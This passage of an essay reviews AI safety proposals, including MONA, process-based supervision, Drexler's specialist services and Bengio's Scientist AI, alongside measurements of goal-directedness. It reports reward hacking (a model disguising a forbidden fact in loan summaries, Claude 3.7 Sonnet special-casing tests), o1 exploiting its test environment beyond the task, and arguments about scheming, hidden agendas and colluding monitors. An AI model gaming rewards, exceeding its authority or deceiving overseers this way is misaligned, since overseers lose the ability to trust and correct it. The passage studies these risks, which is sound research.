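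These comparisons are good evidence that the training objective can determine whether a system learns to set up later rewards, even when its model and its overseer's scores stay the same. They are weaker evidence about the drive to act. The agent in the grid game still pushes a box into a hole, as its trainers wanted. MONA removed the reward for one kind of scheme, and the experiments did not test whether the agent had goals it would carry into another game.

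### What the overseer has to know

How well MONA prevents reward hacking depends heavily on where its approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan test with approval based on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each summary, and the summary earned approval if the decision was right. The hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that swayed the frozen copy.

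The original grid game had the advantage of an overseer who knew exactly how good each move was. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this overseer with two simple statistical models. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, the other estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what its designers intended in only 11.9 per cent of games.

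Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he did most of them only once. He warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His experiment therefore doesn't show that an imperfect overseer can keep an agent honest, and longer training might have brought back either the ability or the hack. He checked the original figures using the released data but didn't repeat the full training, so they have not yet been independently replicated.

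Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA would earn as much reward from the task as any other method if the overseer's approval reflected exactly how well the best possible agent would do after each step. Real overseers have less foresight, so MONA can perform worse in practice. The paper's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder would have trained the program not to play it. Losing such moves may be worthwhile when the overseer can't trust the final score, since an incomprehensible move could also be a way of cheating.

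But the agent doesn't have to be as limited as its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each possible step, an agent that maximises the two scores will do at least as well as the expert. An engineer may see that an impeller gives her a better start than her own, even if she would never have thought of it. The agent can offer her such improvements at every step, whereas an agent trained to imitate her would only offer the impeller she would have designed herself.

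One reader of the researchers' blog post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, worried that the method would produce actions that look good to the overseer but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, gave the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. Its overseer might carelessly approve a click on the menu, but she would then see the menu and approve going back. He expected the agent to waste some clicks but still be usable. The same reader asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah answered that it often lowers the measured reward and that, in early 2025, there wasn't much serious reward hacking to prevent. The paper also advises against using MONA on the systems of that period.

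### Byrnes's doubts

Byrnes had examined the same idea earlier under the name *process-based supervision*, after a long discussion with Karnofsky. In the version he describes, the AI thinks for a while without access to the internet or to people, then proposes a step that requires such access, such as sending an email. Auditors stop a small fraction of these proposals before anyone carries them out and judge how sensible they look. Training then adjusts only the thinking the AI did since its previous proposal.

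Byrnes agrees that never rewarding the consequences of an action solves one problem. An AI trained on outcomes might gain a little money or influence without anyone noticing, do its task better as a result, and become a bit bolder after each round of training. Training that doesn't reward those results can't reinforce the habit.

Byrnes doubts that process-based supervision does much to stop an AI that has never sought power in training from suddenly doing so when it gets the chance. He worries about the thinking the AI does before each proposal. If the AI may think for an hour before it writes an email, training rewards whatever thinking leads to the best-looking email. That could include setting subgoals, planning ahead, inventing new strategies and working out how the auditor will react. Although the company checks every email, it supervises only the outcome of each hour of thinking. Shortening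 the hour would reassure Byrnes, but he would then doubt that the AI could do much useful work.

Byrnes also expects such an AI to develop preferences about the future, even though training optimizes only for the next audit's score. An auditor approves of an email partly because she expects it to help the project. An AI that wanted the pump finished would therefore tend to write emails that score well, and the audits would reinforce that desire. Acting on the desire might stop earning good scores only in some unfamiliar situation, where the AI could do irreversible harm before training corrected it. Training with such a short horizon could plausibly produce a lasting goal this way, but that doesn't show the goal would be dangerous, since an AI might equally come to want whatever its auditors approve of.

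Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its future selves to them. They write that the training gives no incentive to do this but can't rule it out. They don't think it will necessarily happen, while Byrnes thinks the AI will probably have longer-term preferences.

Byrnes feels more strongly about the drawbacks. An agent that cares only about its next audit is much stranger than a bored employee. He compares it to someone who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send and that her boss will then judge her on that email alone. He imagines such an AI designing an aeroplane and proposing to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. To reward the proposal properly, the auditor has to recognise that this question, out of a thousand similar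 ones, is the one that would move the project forward, and she may need to know almost as much about the project as the AI does.

Questions that would help the AI learn are particularly hard to judge. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can't see whether it is really unsure, so training rewards requests that look as if they would clear up confusion. In the search for the pressure at which a seal fails, an engineer can see that a test in the middle of the range will halve the possibilities, but few design problems are so easy to check.

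Judging steps doesn't always make a system worse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reported in 2023 that feedback on each step of a solution gave better results than feedback on the final answer. But this doesn't test Byrnes's objection about context, because a mathematician can check a line of algebra without knowing the history of a project. The MONA experiments don't test it either, since each language task had only two steps and the longer game took place on sixteen squares. Byrnes says that he has in mind future AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does, and that his conclusions might not apply to language models.

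In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025), Byrnes argues that almost every reward function in the research literature will eventually lead to AI that pretends to cooperate while it looks for opportunities to do serious harm. He thinks this applies to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining. How much a developer relies on each stage may therefore matter as much as how it designs the rewards.

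### Do hard puzzles make an AI driven?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to become more and more driven as companies train it to solve hard problems, whether or not developers intend this. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they concede that not every hard problem needs a driven AI. Alzheimer's disease, they suggest, might be treatable with a simple drug that an AI with good intuitions could find. They think curing cancer is more likely to need a deep understanding of human biology. Curing ageing seems to them to need an AI dogged and strategic enough to develop an "incredibly deep" understanding of biochemistry.

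Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI tested in a security exercise in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault had kept the program from running. o1 found an opening in the test system around the exercise and used it to start the program and get the text. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that OpenAI had trained o1 to be good at puzzles in general, not to be a hacker, and they write that the driven behaviour "comes automatically".

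The blocked simulation shows how this could happen. If developers reward only the right answer, a model that gives up gets no reward, and training strengthens whatever gets past the obstacle. But this depends on the reward as well as the puzzle's difficulty. A developer who scored each step could use the same puzzles and reward a model for reporting the fault. "Automatically" fairly describes what tends to happen when developers reward only answers.

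Task-bound persistence explains what o1 did at least as well as a standing goal does. o1 was trying to get a piece of text it had been assigned to find, and nothing in the example shows it pursuing anything further once it had the text, or refusing to stop. It had also been invited to look for weaknesses in a computer system, so it might have been more cautious about the limits of a different task. Even so, the example is a reason to worry about task-bound persistence, because o1 acted on a part of the system that nobody had asked it to touch.

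*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the same supplement, describes a case more relevant to Soares's claim about mismatched targets. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected values without solving the problem. Some users said it also hid these shortcuts in other files. Yudkowsky and Soares blame training methods that reward any cheating a model can get away with. The model behaved as if its goal were to pass tests rather than to write the working code users wanted, apparently in more than one job.

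A tendency like that doesn't fit neatly under either task-bound persistence or a standing goal. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a *reward-seeker* as an AI that wants a high reward on its current episode, meaning one task from start to finish. It would have the same motive in every job but no reason to use one job to prepare for the next. The pump designer would not use the bicycle rack to build up trade credit. If the company cancelled the pump, though, a reward-seeker would stop only if it expected a higher reward for stopping than for carrying on.

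We can't tell from high training scores which of these motives an AI has. In December 2025, Redwood Research stated the general principle that we should expect an AI to have motives that lead it to behave in ways that get those motives selected. Researchers have variously predicted that AI will pursue reward itself, acquire a collection of habits that depend on the situation, or end up with an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three could produce the agent that borrows a login, and the workaround would score 0.6 in each case. The agent might want the reward, it might have learned to get past error messages, or it might be earning its developers' trust for some later purpose.

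Researchers could distinguish these motives by testing copies of one model from before and after training on hard puzzles. Each copy would get a task with an unexpected obstacle, a task that is withdrawn halfway through, and a task that offers a chance to advance an earlier, unrelated one. If training increased only persistence, that would support the task-bound reading of o1. If the trained copy stopped less readily or used the later task to advance the earlier one, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Training another copy on the same puzzles, with an overseer scoring each step, would show how much the results depended on the reward.

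The MONA experiments contain part of this comparison. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary, outcome-based training first taught the model a trick that needed little coordination between its two steps, and later a better one that needed more, so the model had become better at using one step to set up the next. The model's existing tendencies also mattered. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning the forbidden fact openly, but the model still learned to disguise the fact, probably because it had been reluctant to mention such things before this training began. Each task ended after two steps and nobody withdrew one midway, so the experiments don't show whether the model would have stopped when told to.

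## Proposals for AI that answers and designs but has no goals

Changing the rewards still leaves one large network that has learned about people, money and power as well as pumps. Some researchers would instead change the system so that whatever does the designing lacks something it would need to pursue a goal. Eric Drexler, an engineer who did early work on molecular machines, would mainly limit what each part knows, remembers and is allowed to do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would let the system know as much as possible but give it no preferences about what happens.

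### Drexler's specialists

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) supposes that AI systems can already build systems more intelligent than themselves, that nobody can see what is going on inside them, and that companies will use them anyway. He proposes asking such a system for the smallest AI that can still learn, rather than the most intelligent one. He uses *distillation* to mean shrinking the AI towards its *minimum description length* (MDL), the length of its shortest full description.

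The smallest learner would leave out anything it could learn later. It would omit a dictionary, which takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach. It would have to be taught the words, because it couldn't work out the Chinese word for water from mathematics. It would omit plans for the outside world for the same reason. A plan to mislead a particular chief engineer requires facts about that engineer, which don't help with learning to learn.

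Engineers would then teach each copy of the empty learner one subject and control all the information it received, a practice Drexler calls *knowledge metering*. One copy might learn how water flows and another how motors heat up, and neither would learn any politics. The engineers could also start every job from the same saved state (*checkpoint/restart*), so a specialist would carry no information from the pump job to the bicycle rack job.

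Metering limits what Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call situational awareness, and restarting removes the memory a system would need to carry out a scheme over several jobs. Neither removes a goal already in the saved state, because every restart would bring it back. Drexler relies on distillation to remove such goals. He considers whether an AI might hide a plan inside structures the learner needs, and answers that the distilling system could build new, compact structures without anyone having to understand the old ones.

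This works only if the distilling system isn't itself hiding the plan. Drexler therefore assumes that AI becomes able to improve AI before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that researchers can return to a harmless saved version and repeat development in that order.

AlphaZero is a small example of the kind of specialist he has in mind. It became superhuman at chess and Go using only the rules and games against itself, so its training included no information about people. Developers of language models have taken the opposite approach, since a network learns a great deal about people in pretraining, before anyone asks it to design a pump.

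### An engineering office made of programs

In an appendix, Drexler describes how specialist programs could design things together with people. The user talks to a program that understands engineering language and sketches. A *specification generator* turns the conversation into a purely physical description, such as 40 litres a minute, three metres and 60 watts. Some programs propose designs, others score them by calculation and simulation, and the cycle repeats as needed. An *explainer* translates the results for the user and reports any requirement that is ambiguous or impossible to meet.

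The office uses the trial and error that difficult design seems to need, but only on paper. The program that talks to the user does no engineering, and the programs that do the engineering receive no description of the user, so Yudkowsky's result function R covers only the pump.

The office can also learn from its work without any specialist remembering a job. A *curator* stores good new designs in a catalogue for later projects to use. The catalogue is therefore the most obvious way for something to pass from the pump job to the bicycle rack job. Drexler suggests storing each design in a short standard form, partly because such designs are easier to find and reuse. A short form also leaves less room for anything hidden.

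He doesn't claim that these methods guarantee safety. He points out that circuit design and strategic planning both involve working out the means to an end, and that they lie on the same continuum. Specialist systems that are each safe could also be dangerous in combination, and it can be very hard to judge what a system could infer from what it has learned. For example, a long run of specifications for hospital pumps contains some information about hospitals.

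### Services and institutions

Drexler later applied the same idea to AI as a whole. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a collection of *AI services*, each of which does a limited job with limited time and resources and then delivers a result. Some services develop new ones, so the collection could take on almost any task, although no single service would have to be good at everything or keep a goal after finishing its job.

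In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a recent summary of two years of essays, Drexler compares a collection of AI systems to the institutions that build spacecraft. Competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose a plan, and specialised systems carry out parts of it with fixed budgets and authority. His 2015 proposal limited what the specialised systems knew. This one allows superhuman ability in every role, but limits each system's task and powers and leaves long-term goals to people.

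Drexler accepts much of the case for *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals make the same intermediate aims useful, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. He thinks it often holds for systems that persistently pursue unlimited goals, but he doesn't think a highly capable system must have them. Evolution selected animals that preserved themselves, whereas developers select models that perform tasks. A system that has to finish a job on time and within budget has a reason to use fewer resources.

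That is true of the job as the company describes it. But the agent that borrowed a login to start its simulation also had a limited job, and it still learned from outcome-based training to exceed its authority. Drexler lists reward hacking and deceptive behaviour among the remaining risks, and regards them as problems of engineering and governance. He expects collusion to be difficult when some systems criticise and monitor others. Such monitoring would help less if the proposer and critic were copies of one model with the same ulterior motive, so he recommends training them differently.

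### Bengio's three pillars

Drexler's arrangement still contains systems that steer towards results. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would not steer towards any outcome in the world. They call it *Scientist AI*, after an idealised scientist who wants only to understand.

They divide agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They define *goal-directedness* as a system's capacity to prefer one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal, and *intelligence* as its ability to gain knowledge and reason with it. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that learns only to report the right probability that a pump is faulty has no such preference, but it would gain one if its developers counted each faulty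 pump twice in training.

Bengio and colleagues hold that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control. In their proposed system, they keep intelligence, try to eliminate goal-directedness and sharply limit affordances. The system outputs only a probability. Each properly posed question has only one right probability, so in theory the system has no freedom in choosing its answer. It displays that answer, as Karnofsky's tool would.

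### Two theories of why the pump fails

A Scientist AI has two parts. The *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and the *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The weight of a theory T after seeing data D is its *posterior probability*:

P(T | D) ∝ P(D | T) × P(T)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(D | T) is the probability of the data if the theory is true, and P(T) is the theory's *prior*, its weight before the data came in. Bengio and colleagues halve the prior for each extra bit (a single yes-or-no choice) needed to write the theory down, so simpler theories get a higher prior.

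To find the probability of an answer Y to a question X, the system asks what each theory predicts and averages the predictions by weight:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Σ means adding up over all the theories. Suppose the pump stopped on a hot afternoon, and the world model has only two theories. Either a worn seal is letting in air, or the motor is overheating. The motor theory takes one more bit to write down, so the priors are 2/3 for the seal and 1/3 for the motor. The chance of a failure on such an afternoon is 20 per cent under the seal theory and 60 per cent under the motor theory.

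For the seal, 2/3 × 0.2 is about 0.13, and for the motor, 1/3 × 0.6 is 0.2. Scaled to add up to one, the weights are 0.4 for the seal theory and 0.6 for the motor theory. The company now asks whether the pump will fail again within a month if given a new seal. The chance of this is 10 per cent under the seal theory and 80 per cent under the motor theory, so the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

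A system that used only the likelier theory would have answered 0.8. Averaging matters most when a less likely theory predicts harm. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of water getting into the wiring overnight if the seal is worn, and no chance if the motor is overheating. The average is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.12, whereas the likelier theory alone gives zero. Given the average, a company that refused any risk above 5 per cent would rightly switch the pump off.

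Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate both calculations. The inference machine could train on examples generated by the world model. They compare this with Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but playing well takes a large network. With more computing power, the answers should approach the single correct probability, which would make the system both safer and more accurate.

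This holds only in the limit, though. A search through theories can miss a good one, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories about particular subjects. They also note that systems with an explicit world model have generally done worse when they had to learn the model than when they were given it, as in Go.

### Choosing a test without an agent

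Scientists also have to decide what to find out next, which looks more like the work of an agent. Bengio and colleagues would base the choice on the same probabilities. A test is worth doing if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty about which theory is right. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the weight of each theory. Entropy is one bit when two theories are equally likely and zero when one is certain. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, it is 0.97 bits. A test's *information gain* is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the result.

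| Test | Chance of a "yes" if the seal is to blame | Chance of a "yes" if the motor is to blame | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the motor with a fan: does the pump still fail? | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.51 bits |
| Inspect the seal: is there visible wear? | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.11 bits |
| Run the pump at top speed: does it fail? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 bits |

The fan test is the best of these. If the pump still fails, the weight of the seal theory rises to 0.86, and if it runs, the weight of the motor theory rises to 0.93. The test at top speed would probably be the most dramatic, but the company would learn nothing about the cause from it, because both theories predict the same result. The search for the pressure at which the seal fails followed the same rule, since each test in the middle of the range gave one bit of information.

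When the number of possible tests is huge, the system would need another network to propose them. Bengio and colleagues would train it with *generative flow networks*, a method that teaches a network to produce each option with a probability proportional to its score, rather than always producing the highest-scoring one. To learn the scores, the system would imagine a test, pick a theory according to its weight and draw a result from that theory's predictions. People would then perform or simulate the proposed tests. The network would thus learn from calculations about tests nobody has run, whereas an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning in the laboratory would learn from the consequences of its own tests.

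The generator still steers towards high information gain. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a system might try to tamper with its sources of information, and they would exclude tampering from the set of allowable experiments. Their scoring also helps, because it gives a test no credit for making later tests possible. The generator would not score higher by requesting control of the laboratory to prepare for later tests. But it might also fail to suggest buying a better pressure gauge, which reveals nothing by itself but would improve every later test.

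### Teaching facts without teaching motives

Most of what people know about the world is in text, and people write for purposes of their own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe how LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio is developing the system, would deal with this. Before training, a process called *contextualisation* would rewrite "the motor never overheats" as "the supplier's brochure states that the motor never overheats". The new sentence is true even if the brochure is wrong. The system has to work out separately whether the motor overheats, using all the evidence, including what suppliers tend to claim.

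A standard language model learns to continue a text such as a brochure, whereas the Scientist AI would learn to explain why somebody wrote it, and must consider that its claims may be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that models trained on text mentioning undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. If the Scientist AI treats such text only as evidence about the people who wrote it, it should be less likely to imitate them. But this depends on whether training keeps statements about what somebody claimed separate from statements about what is true, even in fields where almost all the data consists of claims. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an assumption that needs testing, and specifies what contextualisation must achieve without giving a finished method for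 doing it.

Their other requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing that happens in the world because of the system's answers may affect its training. Developers may not reward an answer for leading to a good result, or choose between two versions of the system based on which did better after release. They may, however, add later events to the data for a future version. This requirement is stricter than MONA, which withholds credit for later results but still bases rewards on an overseer's forecast of them.

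The 2026 paper also contains a mathematical argument for safety from harms that would take many coordinated false answers, such as repeatedly calling the steps of a dangerous plan safe. The probability that training produces a predictor capable of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly generated ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

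Those numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues expect R and C to be small because long, coordinated deception is rare among random networks and consequence-invariant training doesn't reward it, but the inequality doesn't establish that they are small. Yudkowsky, however, expects training on hard problems to produce general ways of steering towards results. If the most accurate predictors worked like that, training for accuracy could favour dangerous ones, and C might be large. The two sides would have to measure R and C to settle the disagreement.

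### How agency could come back

A user could deliberately turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next, carrying out the answers and reporting the results. Bengio and colleagues also describe ways that it might become one without anyone intending it.

A system that tried to be accurate over the long run would benefit from making the world easier to predict. The proposed safeguard is to fix the data and the training objective in advance, so that the system can reduce its error only by changing its own internal settings.

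Some forecasts can also make themselves true. Suppose a supplier's customers will leave if they read that it will probably go bankrupt. Its chance of bankruptcy is 80 per cent if they leave and 5 per cent if they stay. Either forecast would be accurate if customers read it, so even an honest predictor's choice between them would affect whether the supplier survives. One safeguard is to ask the predictor what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. The customers would then stay, so the only correct answer is 5 per cent.

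But the answer to this question may not match what happens once people read it. If the pump has a 60 per cent chance of failing this month when nobody reads the forecast, engineers who do read it may service the pump and cut the chance to 10 per cent. The forecast is still useful as a warning, but not to somebody who needs to know what will happen. LawZero's more recent approach is to ask what would happen if each possible answer were given. If more than one answer would prove accurate, separate code picks one by a written rule. The choice between 5 and 80 per cent is still a preference about the world, but people can read the rule and object to it. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

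Questions with impossible premises also leave the AI's answer unconstrained. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If somebody asks how likely the seal is to leak given that the pump is both running and switched off, B has probability zero and the result is 0/0, which is undefined. Training can't favour any answer over another, so a hidden preference could determine which one the AI gives. Bengio and colleagues would reject contradictory questions, and those with an extremely unlikely premise if an answer might do harm.

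They would also give the system no memory between questions, much as Drexler restarts his specialists. The system might still work out its situation from the wording of a question, so they suggest leaving out any reference to the AI. Where that isn't possible, the questioner can specify that the AI is cut off from the world.

A theory could still explain the data well while containing a hidden agenda. Bengio and colleagues answer that the agenda would make the theory longer, lowering its prior probability. Ten extra bits would divide the prior by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a serious plan would need many more. Good predictions can easily outweigh ten bits, since a theory that made each of 1,000 observations 1 per cent more probable would gain a factor of about 21,000. The same theory without the agenda would score higher still, but training might not find it. The penalty therefore makes hidden agendas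 less likely without ruling them out, and Bengio and colleagues call for more research on this threat.

### Thinking, designing and predicting people

Yudkowsky's early remark that even a question-answerer needs goals to decide how to think applies here too, because somebody or something has to decide which theories to consider. Fornasiere and colleagues give that job to a *generator*, which proposes ideas and arguments quite freely, while a neutral *estimator* assigns the probabilities. The generator may produce misleading arguments as long as the estimator judges them fairly, just as a mathematician can check a proof without trusting its author.

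This is a good answer to the worry about thinking, which consists of internal steps. But the estimator can catch a false step more easily than a missing one. A generator with the goal of getting the company to replace the motor could offer five sound arguments about heat and leave out the seal. Bengio and colleagues would penalise arguments whose probabilities are inconsistent. This should expose some omissions, especially where the estimator's quick answer differs from the one it reaches through the argument.

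An estimator doesn't draw pumps, so to get a design the company would have to search for a drawing that the estimator gives a high probability of success. This is Yudkowsky's search, with the estimator supplying the result function R. Drexler's evaluators model only physics, but a Scientist AI would also model how people behave. If the company asked which drawing was most likely to satisfy the chief engineer, the search could find one that misled her. It would be much safer to ask whether a pump built from the drawing would lift 40 litres a minute on less than 60 watts. The company would therefore still have to choose its question carefully, even though the estimator has no preferences. The 2025 paper warns of a version of this problem, in which asking the system for plans might bring back the dangers of maximising a reward.

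Another objection is that predicting a clever agent may require simulating one. To forecast how a cunning supplier will negotiate, the system has to work through the supplier's strategy. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can model planning and deception without engaging in either, and that the system outputs a probability rather than a move in the negotiation.

The reply separates prediction from motive, but someone could still extract the ability to scheme from the system. Fornasiere and colleagues would therefore stop public users from asking how agents would behave, including what an expert chemist would do in the user's place. That would block many dangerous requests, but also some ordinary ones, such as how a supplier will respond to a lower offer.

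Something inside the network might also pursue an aim while giving plausible explanations. The 2026 paper requires the system to put its reasoning into explicit statements that people can inspect, but it concedes that some internal representations might never appear in words. Its argument then relies on coordinated deception being rare, and therefore depends again on R and C.

### What LawZero has built so far

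No complete Scientist AI appears to exist, and none of LawZero's published work shows one performing as well as the leading models. Fornasiere and colleagues write that the work is under way and that they plan to test each component at increasing scales. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

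The one experiment on LawZero's list of research papers studied existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at one sentence and then asked the models which sentence it was. The models easily identified it, often with perfect accuracy. This result is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but the experiment did not test how well a Scientist AI would predict or design. The list leaves out the 2026 safety paper, so LawZero may have other results.

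The 2025 plan also has a short-term version, which would adapt an existing language model to estimate the risk of another AI's actions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The adapted model would forecast the likely consequences, and other, partly independent safeguards would also check the proposal. This version would be easier to build, but it would start from a network that had learned by imitating people, which the long-term plan is meant to avoid.

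Training from scratch is a much larger commitment. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training the best models. LawZero has to show that its method can compete despite such a departure. LawZero could start small by training a contextualised predictor and an ordinary language model on the same documents with the same computing power. Researchers could then compare how accurately the two predict events that happened after the documents were written, and how often each repeats a false claim common in the documents.

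## What recent AI systems show about ability and drive

Nobody appears to have built a complete Scientist AI, so the evidence about ability and drive has to come from the language models that companies already train. These models can do far harder work than they could in 2024, and in 2026 several of them acted outside the limits of their tests. To learn whether the drive came with the ability, researchers need to measure the two separately. A successful break-in takes both, and a system that leaves a job unfinished may have been unable to do it or may have stopped trying.

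### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) built on this idea, measuring how much attributing a goal to a system improves the prediction.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. An observer who ignored the cheese would give each direction a probability of 0.5. An observer who supposed that the mouse was after the cheese, but not very reliably, would give the cheese's direction 0.8. The score of a prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

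With the goal: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Without the goal: ln 0.5 = −0.69

The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

For harder problems, the prediction gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is how well the action would serve the supposed goal on average and β is how reliably the system pursues that goal. The researchers choose the β that makes the predictions fit best. If U is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best β for this mouse is ln 2, which gives the 0.8 used above.

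The same calculation can put numbers on Christiano's distinction between wanting efficiency and answering a request for it. Suppose the company asks for the most efficient pump half the time and the cheapest the other half, and three AI designers respond in different ways:

| Designer | Efficient pumps when asked for efficient | Efficient pumps when asked for cheap | Score towards efficiency | Score towards meeting the request |
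|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows requests | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leans towards efficiency | 100% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Ignores requests | 100% | 100% | 0.69 | 0 |

The designer that leans towards efficiency mostly does what the company asks, but it also keeps a slight preference for efficiency from job to job. If the company had only ever asked for efficient pumps, it could not have told the three designers apart.

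The measure detects only goals that somebody thinks to test. For example, a designer that was really accumulating trade credit might score close to zero when tested for efficiency. The score can also change in a new situation, so a low score in the laboratory is limited reassurance. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little, because any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on a grid of 40 squares, a much simpler setting than that of a system working on the internet for days. They found that an agent's score fell as the goal became easier to reach, because reaching an easy goal is weak evidence of trying.

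### Do models use the ability they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The models worked with virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement had a random error, typically about 10 per cent. The researchers first tested how accurately the model estimated a block's height when that was its only job, then calculated how tall a tower it would build with the same accuracy. The score was the model's gain over random towers divided by the gain its accuracy allowed, so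 a model that measured poorly could still score 1 if it made full use of the accuracy it had. For example, if random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the model's accuracy allowed 18 and it built 17, it would score (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

In a second task, models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, they also had to build the towers while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and extracts from Wikipedia interrupted them. The last task combined all of this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

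Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and built a poor tower without doing so. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers it was given instructions for, but it did no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. One model did better when told to "really go for it", but it still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

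A model can have an ability and use little of it. Everitt and colleagues found no strong relation between how able the models were and how fully they used their abilities, which counts against a very tight link between ability and drive. But they measured effort only towards goals in the prompt. A developer may have trained a model to keep its answers short, and an apparent lack of effort could result from that earlier training. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions, so the findings may not apply to the models that developers now train for long tasks.

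*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combined tests of an agent's behaviour with *probes*, simple programs designed to read information from a network's internal activity. Irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected the agent's behaviour, but changing the environment without making the task harder had little effect. Probes could in principle reveal a goal that an agent has no opportunity to act on, which no test of behaviour can do.

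### Ten steps that predict hundreds

Soares predicted that wanting and success at long tasks would rise together. The closest thing to a statistical test of this is *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, which Brown, Du Toit and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025. They built short, simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and compared models' scores with their results on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix. Scores on an adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench results, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Three other short tests had correlations above 0.8. Scores on one test of about ten steps closely tracked scores on many tests that took hundreds of steps.

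The strength of this evidence depends on how many models the researchers compared, and the abstract gives no number. A correlation of 0.95 across five models would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to nearly 1, while across twenty models the range would be about 0.88 to 0.98. The researchers call their results preliminary, report large error bars on their predictions and suggest testing more models.

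Even a reliable correlation between scores on two tests would not show that either skill depends on the other, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. The strongest result concerned adaptability, which a system needs for any long job, even if it stops as soon as someone cancels the job.

### Mathematics on request

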